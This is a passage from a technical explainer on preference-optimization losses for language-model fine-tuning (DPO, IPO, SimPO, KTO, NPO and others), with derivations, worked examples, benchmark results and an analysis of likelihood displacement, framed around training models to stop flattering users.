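Its gradient lowers s and raises s′, both with strength σ(s − s′). This strength is 0.5 when the scores are equal and less than 0.01 once the bad token's score is five points lower. Good outputs again get the ordinary SFT loss. Adolphs and colleagues then had the trained model write new replies, labelled them with a classifier, and trained again on the larger set. This iterative version gave the best overall results on their three tasks: avoiding toxic replies, avoiding contradictions and holding open-ended conversations.

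CRINGE suits collections of bad replies with no matching good ones, such as replies that users marked with a thumbs-down. It is less suited to training against a persona, because in a flattering sentence the most likely replacement for "brilliant" may be "superb". Training would then raise the probability of one flattering word while lowering that of another.

SLiC (2023) compares whole answers. Its loss, which Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, list alongside those of several later methods, is:

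max(0, δ − G + B) − λG

The developer chooses a target margin, δ. While the good output leads by less than δ, the comparison term, called a hinge loss, raises G and lowers B with equal, constant strength. Once the lead reaches δ, the hinge loss is zero, and only the last term, the SFT loss with weight λ, continues to raise the good output. The hinge loss is simple and has a clear stopping point, but it is hard to choose a single δ for answers of different lengths.

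### Deriving DPO

DPO comes from an objective that developers were already using in reinforcement learning. Suppose every answer y to a prompt has a reward r(y), a number that is higher for better answers. Write P(y) for the probability that the model in training gives the answer and P₀(y) for its probability under the reference model. The objective is to maximise:

average of r(y) − β × average of [log P(y) − log P₀(y)]

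Both averages are over answers sampled from the model being trained. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from the reference model. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. A larger β increases the penalty for moving away from the reference.

Rafailov and colleagues start from a known solution to this problem. The best possible model is:

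P*(y) = P₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of P₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing the objective in terms of P* gives β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between P and P*. The first term does not depend on P, and the KL divergence is smallest when P equals P*, so P* maximizes the objective.

Suppose there are only two answers, equally probable under the reference model, with rewards of 1 and 0. The best model gives the better answer 73% of the time if β is 1, and 99.995% of the time if β is 0.1. The reference model's probabilities affect the result in both cases, but much less when β is small.

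Nobody can compute Z for a language model, because the sum includes every possible text. DPO avoids the problem by running the solution backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best model:

r(y) = β[log P*(y) − log P₀(y)] + β log Z

The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons, published in 1952. It treats the chance that a judge prefers one item to another as depending only on the difference between their rewards:

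probability that the good output wins = σ(r(good) − r(bad))

If the rewards are equal, each output wins half the time, and if the good output's reward is higher by 2, it wins 88% of the time. When we write the two rewards in terms of the best model and subtract them, β log Z cancels because both outputs answer the same prompt. This loses nothing useful, since adding the same number to both rewards leaves the comparison unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that comparisons can only determine rewards up to such a shift for each prompt.

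The last step is to replace the unknown best model with the model in training, and to choose its weights so that the observed preferences become as probable as possible. This gives the DPO loss:

−log σ(m), where m = β[(G − G₀) − (B − B₀)]

The scaled margin m measures how much further the good output has risen than the bad one, relative to the reference model. The gradient raises G and lowers B with the same strength, β × σ(−m). The factor σ(−m), called the gradient weight, is the probability that the fitted model still assigns to the wrong ordering. A pair that the model already confidently orders correctly therefore has little influence on later steps. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the gibberish in their baseline to the absence of this weight.

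DPO also handles shared openings better than unlikelihood training does. The words "Three busy weeks are a good start" have the same probability in both outputs because the text before them is the same, so their contributions to G and B cancel.

### A worked example

In this example, β is 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments. The reference model gives the good output a log probability of −40 and the bad output −35, so the bad output is more probable. At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference, so m is 0, the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.693, and the gradient weight is 0.5.

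After some training, the good output is at −38 and the bad one at −45. The good output has risen by 2 and the bad one has fallen by 10, so:

m = 0.1 × [2 − (−10)] = 1.2

The fitted probability that the good output is preferred is σ(1.2) = 0.77. The loss has fallen to −log σ(1.2) = 0.263, and the pair's gradient weight has fallen to 0.23, less than half its starting value.

Ten of the twelve units of improvement came from lowering the bad output. As with the homeowner's pair, the result would be the same if both outputs had ended five units lower, even though the good one would then be less probable than at the start. Researchers call this drop in the good output's probability likelihood displacement, and DPO-Positive, a variant of DPO, adds a penalty for it.

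Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out a wider version of the same gap in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. The loss contains only the answers in the dataset, so multiplying the probabilities of both outputs by the same factor leaves it unchanged, and the leftover probability can go to any other answers. The original objective restricted those other answers because it averaged over everything the model might write.

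DPO's early results explain its popularity. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred the DPO model's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, the method RLCD used. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time.

Rafailov and colleagues preferred to use the model that had written the outputs as the reference model for DPO. When that model was unavailable, they first fine-tuned another on the good outputs and used it instead. Persona data falls between these two cases, because the available model wrote the outputs, but under instructions that the developer then removed. A short round of SFT on the good outputs before DPO is therefore sensible, though it also raises the probability of any features the bad outputs share with the good ones.

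### When every pair agrees

The β in DPO is meant to keep the trained model near the reference, and it does so when judges disagree. Suppose 80 out of 100 people prefer the good output to the bad one. The loss is then lowest when the fitted probability is also 80%, which means m = 1.39. With β at 0.1, the good output's log-probability has to gain 13.9 on the bad one's, relative to the reference, and with β at 1 it has to gain only 1.39. Training settles there because, past that point, the 20 dissenting judgments contribute more to the gradient than the other 80.

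The labels on pairs made by a persona almost never vary. The flattering answer is labelled bad because a flattering instruction produced it, so the label would be the same however many times the developer generated the pair. Fitting a preference of 100% requires σ(m) to equal 1, which no finite m achieves. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) showed that the best model under DPO then gives the losing answer a probability of zero, whatever the value of β. A larger β still slows the fall in that probability, but no longer determines where it stops.

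Kim and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a simplified analysis of single training steps that ignores links between different answers. In this analysis, a DPO step raises an answer's probability whenever its observed win rate is higher than the win rate the model implies. An answer that always wins has an observed rate of 1, and the implied rate is always below 1, so every step raises its probability.

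Human preference data is vulnerable too, since most pairs appear only once and so have no recorded disagreement. But similar pairs often contradict each other. One person prefers the shorter answer and another prefers the longer one, so a model that learns a general preference for short answers lowers the loss on some pairs and raises it on others. In a dataset built to reduce flattery, every pair rewards the same change. The model can lower the loss on all 400 pairs by becoming less agreeable, and no pair penalizes it for going too far.

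Driving a bad answer's probability to zero can damage a model because bad answers share features with good ones. Losing the exact text matters little, since it was already improbable. But flattering answers agree with the user, and agreement is correct when the user's plan is sound. A model trained for too long on pairs that penalize flattery could start to find fault with a café owner who has two years of healthy accounts. Adding a few pairs in which agreement is the good output would counteract this.

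Reinforcement learning with a reward model suffers less from this problem, according to Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, because developers regularise the reward model and its rewards stay finite even for unanimous preferences. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks that protection. The shrinking gradient weight provides some restraint in practice, falling below 0.7% at m = 5. But with β at 0.1, m reaches 5 only after the ratio between the two outputs' probabilities has changed by a factor of e^50. In practice, the learning rate and early stopping provide much of the limit on how far the model moves, which developers may attribute to β.

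### IPO and its bounded target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed identity preference optimization (IPO) for this case. It replaces the endless climb with a fixed target:

[(G − G₀) − (B − B₀) − 1/(2τ)]²

The parameter τ corresponds to β. With τ at 0.1, the target is 5, so the good output should gain exactly 5 on the bad one. The gradient raises G and lowers B when the gain is below the target and does the reverse when it is above, with a strength proportional to the distance from the target. In the worked example, the good output had gained 12, and DPO's gradient was still increasing that gain. IPO's loss would have risen from 25 at the start to 49, and its next step would lower G and raise B.

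The IPO paper compared DPO and IPO on small problems with a handful of possible answers and no language model. With two equally probable answers, one of which always wins, DPO gives the winner a probability of 100% at any β. IPO gives it 62% when τ is 1 and more than 99% when τ is 0.1. In a test with three answers and 18,000 training steps, DPO put all the probability on the winning answer at every regularisation strength tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference when regularisation was strong. These examples show how the losses differ mathematically, but they can't show how much the difference matters in a language model that trains for one pass over a few hundred pairs.

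*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) cites the same weakness in DPO as background to its IPO-based training method. DPO's implied reward has no upper limit and can outweigh the KL penalty.

A bounded target can also be too small. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO adds its target to the reference model's margin. In the worked example the reference margin was −5, so a target of 5 makes the two outputs equally likely. For the homeowner's pair, with a reference margin of −120, the same target leaves the flattering answer ahead by 115. Much of that gap is due to length, but a developer who wants the good output to overtake the bad one has to check the reference margins before choosing τ.

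### Length and the reference model

DPO judges each output by its change from the reference model, but users receive text from the trained model alone. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO, the good output had the higher average log probability per token in only about half of the training pairs. Their method, SimPO (simple preference optimization), trains on that average directly. If the good output has g tokens and the bad one has b, the loss is:

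−log σ(β[G/g − B/b] − γ)

γ is a target margin. The gradient raises G and lowers B, with each term divided by the length of its output, so a long answer doesn't count for more just because it has more tokens. Meng and colleagues got good results with β between 2 and 2.5 and γ between 0.5 and 1.5. This β is not comparable to DPO's because it multiplies averages.

CPO (contrastive preference optimization) also drops the reference model but keeps the total log probabilities, and adds an SFT term:

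−log σ(β[G − B]) − λG

The method comes from *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (CPO, 2024), a paper on machine translation, and was meant to stop the model from producing adequate but imperfect translations. The training data contained a human translation, one from a stronger model and one from the model being trained. *InPars+* (2025) explains that CPO approximates DPO by using a uniform reference, which treats all answers as equally probable. Feng and colleagues use the same name for a different method, which keeps the reference model and compares one good output with several bad ones at once.

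The homeowner's pair shows how the starting gradient weight depends on the loss. The cautious answer started with a log-probability of −300 and the flattering one with −180. Suppose they have 300 and 100 tokens. DPO starts with a gradient weight of 0.5, as it does for every pair. CPO with β at 0.1 starts with a scaled margin of −12 and a weight of more than 0.9999, because it compares total log-probabilities, so the effect of length counts as a preference for flattery. SimPO compares per-token averages of −1.0 and −1.8, so the cautious answer is already ahead. With β at 2 and γ at 1, SimPO's starting weight is 0.35.

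A loss that pushes the model to overcome differences in length can do harm. When Meng and colleagues removed the division by length from SimPO, the trained model wrote longer and worse answers. CPO also doesn't divide by length, but it is probably safer in its original use, translation, than in training on free conversation, because translations of the same sentence have similar lengths.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that dropping the reference model saves 70 to 140 gigabytes of memory for a model with 70 billion parameters, but warns that the trained model can then drift or collapse more easily. A developer who wants to use DPO can still save most of this memory by computing G₀ and B₀ once for every pair and then unloading the reference model.

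Meng and colleagues report that models trained with SimPO stayed close to their starting point even without a KL penalty, and they credit a small learning rate, varied training data and the general robustness of language models. A persona dataset lacks that variety because all its pairs concern one flaw, and often one kind of request, so their finding is less reassuring for persona training.

### Adding the SFT step

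ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), by Hong and colleagues, combines SFT and the comparison in a single stage. It first turns each output's average log probability into a typical token probability, p = e^(G/g) for the good output and q = e^(B/b) for the bad one. The loss is:

−log p − λ log σ(log[p/(1 − p)] − log[q/(1 − q)])

The first term is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss. The second compares the odds of the good and bad outputs (a probability of 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1). Its gradient raises the good output's probability, p, and lowers the bad output's probability, q, until the good output's odds are much higher. The SFT term keeps raising p even after that.

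Hong and colleagues chose odds because the model has not yet learned to answer in the right style when this training begins. In their analysis, comparing probabilities at that stage would suppress the bad output's tokens too harshly, and odds give a milder contrast. ORPO therefore suits a base model that still needs ordinary instruction training, but it loses its main advantage on a chat model that has finished SFT.

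### Unpaired data and bad outputs alone

Generating with personas often leaves gaps. A model may write a good answer to a request and then refuse to write the cruel one. KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization) can use the good answer anyway, because it needs only a label for each output. Its losses are:

for a good output: −λ₁ σ(β[G − G₀] − z)

for a bad output: −λ₂ σ(z − β[B − B₀])

The value z is β times the model's estimated KL divergence from the reference model, so it changes as the model diverges from it. Training raises good outputs above z and lowers bad ones below it. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ let the developer compensate for having many more outputs of one kind. *Relative Preference Optimization* (2024) traces the method's name to Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, which describes how people value gains and losses against a reference point.

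KTO's gradient is strongest for outputs near z, so an output that is already well on the correct side has little effect on training, and neither does one that is very far on the wrong side. DPO instead gives the largest weight to badly misordered pairs. KTO may therefore be less affected by wrong labels, such as a refusal filed under "cruel", but it can also learn too little from difficult examples that are labelled correctly. A bad output also shows less clearly what was wrong when it isn't paired with a good answer to the same request.

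Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses only bad outputs. It comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular content from a trained model. It keeps the bad half of DPO:

−(2/β) log σ(−β[B − B₀])

The gradient lowers B with a strength of 2σ(β[B − B₀]). The strength starts at 1, the same as in plain minimisation of the log probability, and falls as the bad output becomes less probable than it was under the reference. In the worked example, where B had fallen by 10, it would be 0.54. A smaller β delays this fall, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes the loss with no floor.

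NPO suits cases where the developer can recognise the flaw but has no replacement in mind. The loss doesn't reward a candid answer more than a curt or incoherent one, so developers often add an SFT term on other text to keep the model fluent.

### How the losses compare in tests

Meng and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons in 2024. They tuned each method separately and scored the models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 questions on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. The figures below are win rates corrected for length. The base version of Mistral-7B had gone through only SFT, while the instruct version was already a finished chat model.

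| Training | Mistral-7B base | Mistral-7B instruct |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 8.4 | 17.1 |
| SLiC | 10.9 | 24.1 |
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| IPO | 11.8 | 20.3 |
| CPO | 9.8 | 23.8 |
| KTO | 13.1 | 24.5 |
| ORPO | 14.7 | 24.5 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |

SimPO clearly did best, though its inventors ran the test. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 harder technical questions, CPO scored 22.6 on the instruct model, SimPO 21.0 and DPO 16.3, so the order of the methods depends on the benchmark. IPO did poorly on AlpacaEval 2 despite its sounder theory. The pairs in this experiment came from sampling and scoring, and included close and disputed comparisons, for which DPO's restraint still works. The results are therefore weak evidence about pairs whose ranking is nearly certain.

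A 2025 comparison tested whether the more elaborate losses are worth the trouble. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Negative Signals*, trained a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on worked solutions from a stronger model. They first used SFT on 78,000 correct solutions. For the second stage they had 53,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem. Their loss, REDI (from "reinforcement distillation"), is:

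−G/g + α × B/b

This loss raises the good output's average log probability and lowers the bad one's, both with constant strength. It uses no reference model, logistic function or target. The only adjustment is α, set to 0.8 so that the bad outputs count slightly less. The model's average score over five benchmarks was 41.9% after SFT, 47.2% after either DPO or SimPO, 47.7% after this loss with α at 1, and 48.3% with α at 0.8.

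REDI minimises the bad output's log probability directly, which is what produced gibberish for Rafailov and colleagues. It succeeded because training stopped before the loss's lack of a lower bound caused problems. Xu and colleagues made a single pass over the pairs, with a learning rate of one millionth. At that rate, the version with α at 1 learned quickly and then collapsed, with the accuracy and the probabilities of both outputs all falling. With α at 0.8, the model remained stable for the whole run. Lowering α to 0.5 or 0.2 reduced the peak score, since the loss was then closer to SFT alone.

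DPO showed the same trade-off between stability and accuracy. When the initial steps were of similar size, a run with a β of 0.1 was stable and peaked at 78.3% on the MATH-500 benchmark, while one with a β of 0.001 reached 80.9% and then collapsed. The best DPO run in the final comparison used a β of 0.001, a hundredth of Rafailov and colleagues' default. Comparing REDI with DPO at its default β would have made REDI look much better than it is.

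REDI scores 1.1 points higher than DPO, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 on each score. Xu and colleagues chose the best checkpoint of every run, so the scores don't show whether a run collapsed later. Deterioration also shows up immediately on a mathematics benchmark, but a developer training a model not to flatter has no such automatic check. That model could become cold or evasive well before its sentences became incoherent.

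Tuan and Wang offer a loss, ExMATE, that resembles REDI but has a floor. It uses e^(B/b), the bad output's typical token probability, in place of the average log probability:

−G/g + β × e^(B/b)

The second term cannot fall below zero, and its gradient shrinks as the bad output becomes less likely. They recommend it when raising the good output is the priority or when the two outputs are about equally likely. In their experiments, combining DPO with ExMATE gave an 18% higher win rate than combining it with ordinary SFT.

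### Which loss for which data

DPO is a reasonable first choice for pairs like the café owner's, which have two answers of similar length and a reliable label. The developer should test the model on new requests during training and stop when the flaw has gone, since β does not determine when to stop. If DPO changes the model too much too quickly, IPO is worth trying. SimPO is better suited to pairs whose answers differ in length, and KTO to answers that have no partner. The learning rate deserves as much attention as the choice of loss, because a poorly tuned DPO run can perform worse than almost any of the alternatives.

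| Loss | Data it needs | Reference model | What limits the push on the bad output | When it suits the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood | Good and bad outputs, unpaired | No | Fades as each bad token becomes improbable | Repetition, and bad outputs with little wording in common with the good ones |
| CRINGE | Good and bad outputs, unpaired | No | Fades once a likely alternative is ahead | Bad replies collected from users |
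| SLiC | Pairs | No | Stops at a fixed margin | Pairs of similar length |
| DPO | Pairs | Yes | Fades, but has no end point if all labels agree | General use, especially with some disagreement |
| IPO | Pairs | Yes | Reverses beyond a fixed target | Pairs whose ranking is nearly certain |
| SimPO | Pairs | No | Fades beyond a target margin per token | Outputs of different lengths, with varied data |
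| CPO | Pairs | No | Fades as the total margin grows | Translation and other tasks with outputs of equal length |
| ORPO | Pairs | No | Fades as the odds separate | A base model that still needs SFT |
| KTO | Labelled outputs, unpaired | Yes | Fades on both sides of a moving level | Datasets where many outputs have no partner |
| NPO | Bad outputs only | Yes | Fades as the output falls below its reference probability | Removing a flaw with no particular replacement |
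| REDI | Pairs | No | Nothing except a short run and a low learning rate | Reasoning tasks with automatic checks |
| ExMATE | Good and bad outputs | No | Fades as the output becomes improbable | Giving priority to the good output |

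## When training lowers the good output as well

Pairwise losses such as DPO depend on the gap between the good and bad outputs, so the loss can fall while both become less likely, as long as the bad one's probability drops more. In the previous section's worked example, the reference model gave the good output a log probability of −40 and the bad one −35. If training lowers these to −44 and −60, with β at 0.1, the scaled margin is 0.1 × [−4 − (−25)] = 2.1 and the loss is 0.116. This is lower than the 0.263 in the earlier example, where the good output had become more likely, even though the good output is now about 55 times less likely than before training (a factor of e^4).

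When both outputs lose probability, other answers gain it. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named the fall in the good output's probability "likelihood displacement". The paper calls it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the good output, such as a rewording of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse, such as an answer with the opposite meaning.

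Some drop in the log probability of the good outputs is normal. After SFT on these outputs, they resemble samples from the reference model, and the average drop in log probability on such samples is a KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative, so any movement away from the reference model lowers the average. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) cites a 2024 paper by Rafailov and colleagues that predicted such a decline under DPO. A falling curve is therefore weak evidence of damage until the developer knows which answers are gaining probability.

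### How a third answer gains

To predict each token, a language model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, or hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list of the same length, called its unembedding. The model scores a token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

An invented model with three tokens and two-dimensional vectors can produce catastrophic displacement. The unembeddings are (−1, 0) for No, (−1, −1) for Never and (1, 2) for Yes, and the hidden state is (−2, 0). No and Never both score 2, and Yes scores −2. Training the model to prefer No to Never moves the hidden state in the direction that widens the gap between their scores fastest, which is the unembedding of No minus that of Never, or (0, 1).

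| Distance moved | Hidden state | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2, 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 1 | (−2, 1) | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | (−2, 2) | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.47 |
| 3 | (−2, 3) | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The answers No and Never have the same first number, which one can read as what makes them both negative. It cancels in the subtraction, so training does nothing to preserve it. Only the second number remains, and it is largest for Yes. Each unit of movement adds 2 to the score of Yes, subtracts 1 from the score of Never and leaves the score of No unchanged. The probability of No rises at first, while Never loses more probability than Yes gains, and then falls well below its starting point. The margin between No and Never grows throughout.

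The example holds the unembeddings fixed, but real training changes them too. Razin and colleagues show that with one prompt and single-token answers, training only the unembeddings would never lower the good token's probability, so the hidden state must move for it to fall. When both change, the good token's probability rises less or falls more the more its unembedding resembles the bad token's, and the more the unembeddings of other probable tokens point in the direction of the good token's unembedding minus the bad token's.

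### Tests on single words

Razin and colleagues produced the same failure in real models. Each prompt contained a statement and asked whether the model agreed, with a one-token answer. After SFT on the good tokens, they trained each model with DPO on a single prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the average starting probability of the good token and its lowest point during training.

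| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the good token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other forms of yes |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Another form of no, and several forms of yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other forms of yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other forms of no, and also yes and Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of yes |
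| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other forms of sure, and also Maybe, No and Never |

The largest fall in the good token's probability, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless because the probability moved to the same word in lower case or with a leading space. The harmful shifts happened when the good and bad tokens meant nearly the same thing. Results were similar with IPO instead of DPO, and in models that had not been through SFT.

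Earlier work had attributed displacement to long answers, large datasets or limited model capacity, but this experiment shows that it can happen without any of them. Kim and colleagues later found that one gradient step on a single pair made the good output more likely and the bad one less likely, as intended. Many good outputs became less likely only when the step used a whole batch of pairs, which they attribute partly to similarities in meaning between answers to different prompts. The two findings can both hold, despite the apparent contradiction, because Kim and colleagues took one step and Razin and colleagues took many. The three-token example also shows a change in direction over several steps, with the probability of "No" rising before it falls.

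### Predicting which pairs cause it

For longer answers, whether training lowers the good output is easiest to see from the gradients. Let g be the gradient of the good output's log probability and b that of the bad output's. A small DPO step on one pair raises the good output only if g·b is less than |g|², and lowers the bad output only if g·b is less than |b|². If |g| is 1, |b| is 2 and g·b is 1.6, both outputs fall. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this dependence "gradient entanglement". When the two gradients have similar sizes and directions, one of the conditions will probably fail, in which case the outputs rise or fall together.

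Computing gradients for every pair is expensive. Razin and colleagues derived a cheaper measure, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which needs only the hidden states that the model computes when it reads the two outputs:

CHES = (sum of the good output's hidden states) · (sum of the bad output's hidden states) − |sum of the good output's hidden states|²

The CHES score, like the gradient condition, is an overlap minus a squared length, and a higher score should mean more displacement. Suppose the good output's hidden states add up to (3, 1), whose squared length is 10. A bad output with a sum of (4, 2) has an overlap of 14, so its score is 14 − 10 = 4. A bad output with a sum of (1, −2) has an overlap of 1 and a score of −9.

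Razin and colleagues tested this on UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, two public preference datasets. They ranked the pairs by CHES, took groups of 512 from five points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. The higher a group's CHES scores, the more the probability of its good outputs fell, except that in the lowest-scoring group the good outputs became more likely. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict the fall, because the number of words two answers share does not determine how similar their representations are inside the model.

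The score also depends on length. In Llama-3-8B, over 99% of the products between hidden states were positive, so a long bad output adds many positive terms and raises the score. Razin and colleagues therefore filtered data with a version of the score that corrects for the lengths of both outputs.

### Training refusals and getting compliance

Razin and colleagues' most worrying result came from ordinary safety training. They took unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, and sampled two answers to each from the model they were about to train. They used a judge model to label each answer as a refusal or not, and always preferred a refusal to an answer that complied. When both answers refused or both complied, they used a reward model to choose the better one. They then trained with DPO on 85% of the requests.

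After Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out requests. Nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, so a trade-off between safety and helpfulness does not explain the drop. Because the models already refused most requests, over 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals, and training on these resembled training a model to prefer "No" over "Never". Refusal rates also fell when they trained the models only on pairs of two compliant answers.

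Persona data can contain such pairs too, if the negative persona model refuses to play its part.

Razin and colleagues compared three ways of preventing the drop. Adding an SFT term to the loss and keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores both stopped it, but the filtering raised refusal rates further. The pairs it kept mostly contrasted a refusal with a compliant answer. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Training on human-labelled answers from a varied set of models avoided displacement altogether.

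The models in these tests date from 2024 and had at most eight billion parameters. Razin and colleagues did not expect catastrophic displacement everywhere, since DPO had often improved general assistants. Later research has confirmed many times that displacement occurs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven papers that report it, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) still calls it a critical issue for methods that train directly on pairs.

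Methods other than DPO can also lower the probability of the good output. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several answers to each prompt, makes those that score above the group's average more likely and makes the rest less likely. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that the probability of correct answers often barely rose, or fell. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) studied GRPO in agents that use search tools. It traced the problem to the wrong answers' similarity to correct ones, which Razin and colleagues had already identified, and to the wrong answers' low probability, which Razin and colleagues' score does not measure.

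### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) explains why low probability matters. A gradient step that lowers one token's log probability changes the score of every token. The bad token's score falls by the step size times 1 − p, where p is its probability, and every other token's score rises by the step size times its own probability. The score of another token therefore rises a lot if the model already favours that token, and hardly at all if the token is unlikely. The table shows the effect of one large step, of size 1, against a token with a probability of 1%.

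| Token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's favourite | 0.90 | +0.90 | 0.957 |
| A good alternative | 0.06 | +0.06 | 0.028 |
| Another alternative | 0.03 | +0.03 | 0.013 |
| The bad token | 0.01 | −0.99 | 0.002 |

The bad token lost less than one percentage point of probability, but the most likely token gained almost six. Most of that gain came from the other tokens, even though the training did not penalise them. Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect. They prove for simple classifiers that the bad token's probability falls and the most likely token's rises. They report, as a trend rather than a proven result, that the other tokens lose probability. The trend is stronger when the model is more confident in its top token and when the bad token is less likely.

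DPO limits the effect by also raising the probability of the good output. At the first position where the two outputs differ, the upward and downward pushes cancel for every candidate token except the two that appear in the outputs. After that position, the preceding text differs, so each token of the bad output gets only the downward push. This can still affect the good output because the same weights produce both.

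Ren and Sutherland trained small models, with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs. During DPO, the good outputs, the bad outputs, rewordings of each and several kinds of unrelated text all became less likely. To find where the probability had gone, they recorded the model's most likely token at each position in the good outputs. The total log probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. The most likely tokens need not form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this growing confidence explains why over-trained models repeat phrases. Eight passes is a lot for DPO, so these effects should be milder in a typical run.

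Squeezing cannot explain all displacement. In the three-token example, Yes started as the least likely token, so squeezing alone would have favoured No. Yes won because of the geometry of the hidden state. Squeezing also appears in reinforcement learning, where *SPS* (2026) observed that it concentrates probability on the most likely tokens and makes a model's answers less varied.

### Why persona outputs are exposed

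The outputs of a negative persona model are often improbable under the plain prompt, and squeezing is strongest for improbable outputs. DPO's gradient weight doesn't prevent this at the start of training, because it begins at 0.5 however unlikely the bad output already is. The weight shrinks later, but *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studied models that handle both images and text, found that it often shrinks too little to stop easily rejected bad outputs from destabilising training.

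The harm depends on which answers the model is most likely to give under the plain prompt. If it usually gives the homeowner sensible advice, pushing down a grovelling answer moves probability towards that advice, and displacement is harmless or even useful. But a developer training against flattery usually has a model that already flatters somewhat. If its most likely answer mildly endorses the plan, and the bad outputs are caricatures it would never produce, training could make the mild endorsement more likely even though the margin looks excellent. This is an inference from the mechanism, and none of the research described here has tested it on persona data.

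Closely matched pairs carry the opposite risk. The café owner's two answers share their tone, length and much of their wording. This isolates the flattery but may also bring the answers' hidden states close together. The developer can check this by computing the pair's CHES score before training.

### Remedies and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to add an SFT term, −λG, to the DPO loss, which always penalizes a fall in the good output's probability. This helps keep the exact text of the good outputs probable, along with any style they share, but it doesn't fully control what happens elsewhere in the model. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports a run with such a term in which the average implied reward of the good outputs (β times their change in log-probability from the reference) stayed between −0.072 and 0.052, while that of the bad outputs fell to −14.2. There was almost no displacement,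 but the model still got worse at tasks outside the training target.

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies a penalty only when the good output is below its starting point:

−log σ(β[(G − G₀) − (B − B₀) − λ max(0, G₀ − G)])

In the example at the start of this section, the good output had fallen by 4. With λ at 5, the penalty is 20, which cuts the scaled margin from 2.1 to 0.1 and raises the loss from 0.116 to 0.644, barely better than the 0.693 of an untrained model. The good output has to recover before the loss can fall much further. Once it returns to its reference level, the penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. The penalty adds another setting to tune, and it guards only against decline, so the good output may never rise above its reference level.

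DPO-Shift weakens the push on the bad output instead. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the bad output's change by a factor f, slightly below 1:

−log σ(β[(G − G₀) − f(B − B₀)])

In UltraFeedback, the gradients of the good and bad outputs overlapped in 71% of pairs, so a weaker push on the bad output would usually help the good one. A weaker push also reduces the margin between the two, and when f, the factor that scales the push, is small, training resembles SFT. On MT-Bench, where a judge scores answers out of ten, Llama 3-8B scored 6.51 after DPO, 6.12 with f at 0.5 and 6.74 with f at 0.9.

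With f at 0.95, the typical probability of a token in the good outputs was about 22% after DPO-Shift, against 5% after DPO. But the DPO-Shift model scored 6.44 on MT-Bench, slightly below DPO, so raising the good outputs' probability does not by itself produce better answers. With f at 1.05, which strengthens the push on the bad output, the model soon wrote unreadable text. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* suggests using the data to set the balance, with the ratio of the good output's weight to the bad output's at |b|/|g|. Both gradient conditions then hold for that pair, but this requires computing the gradients.

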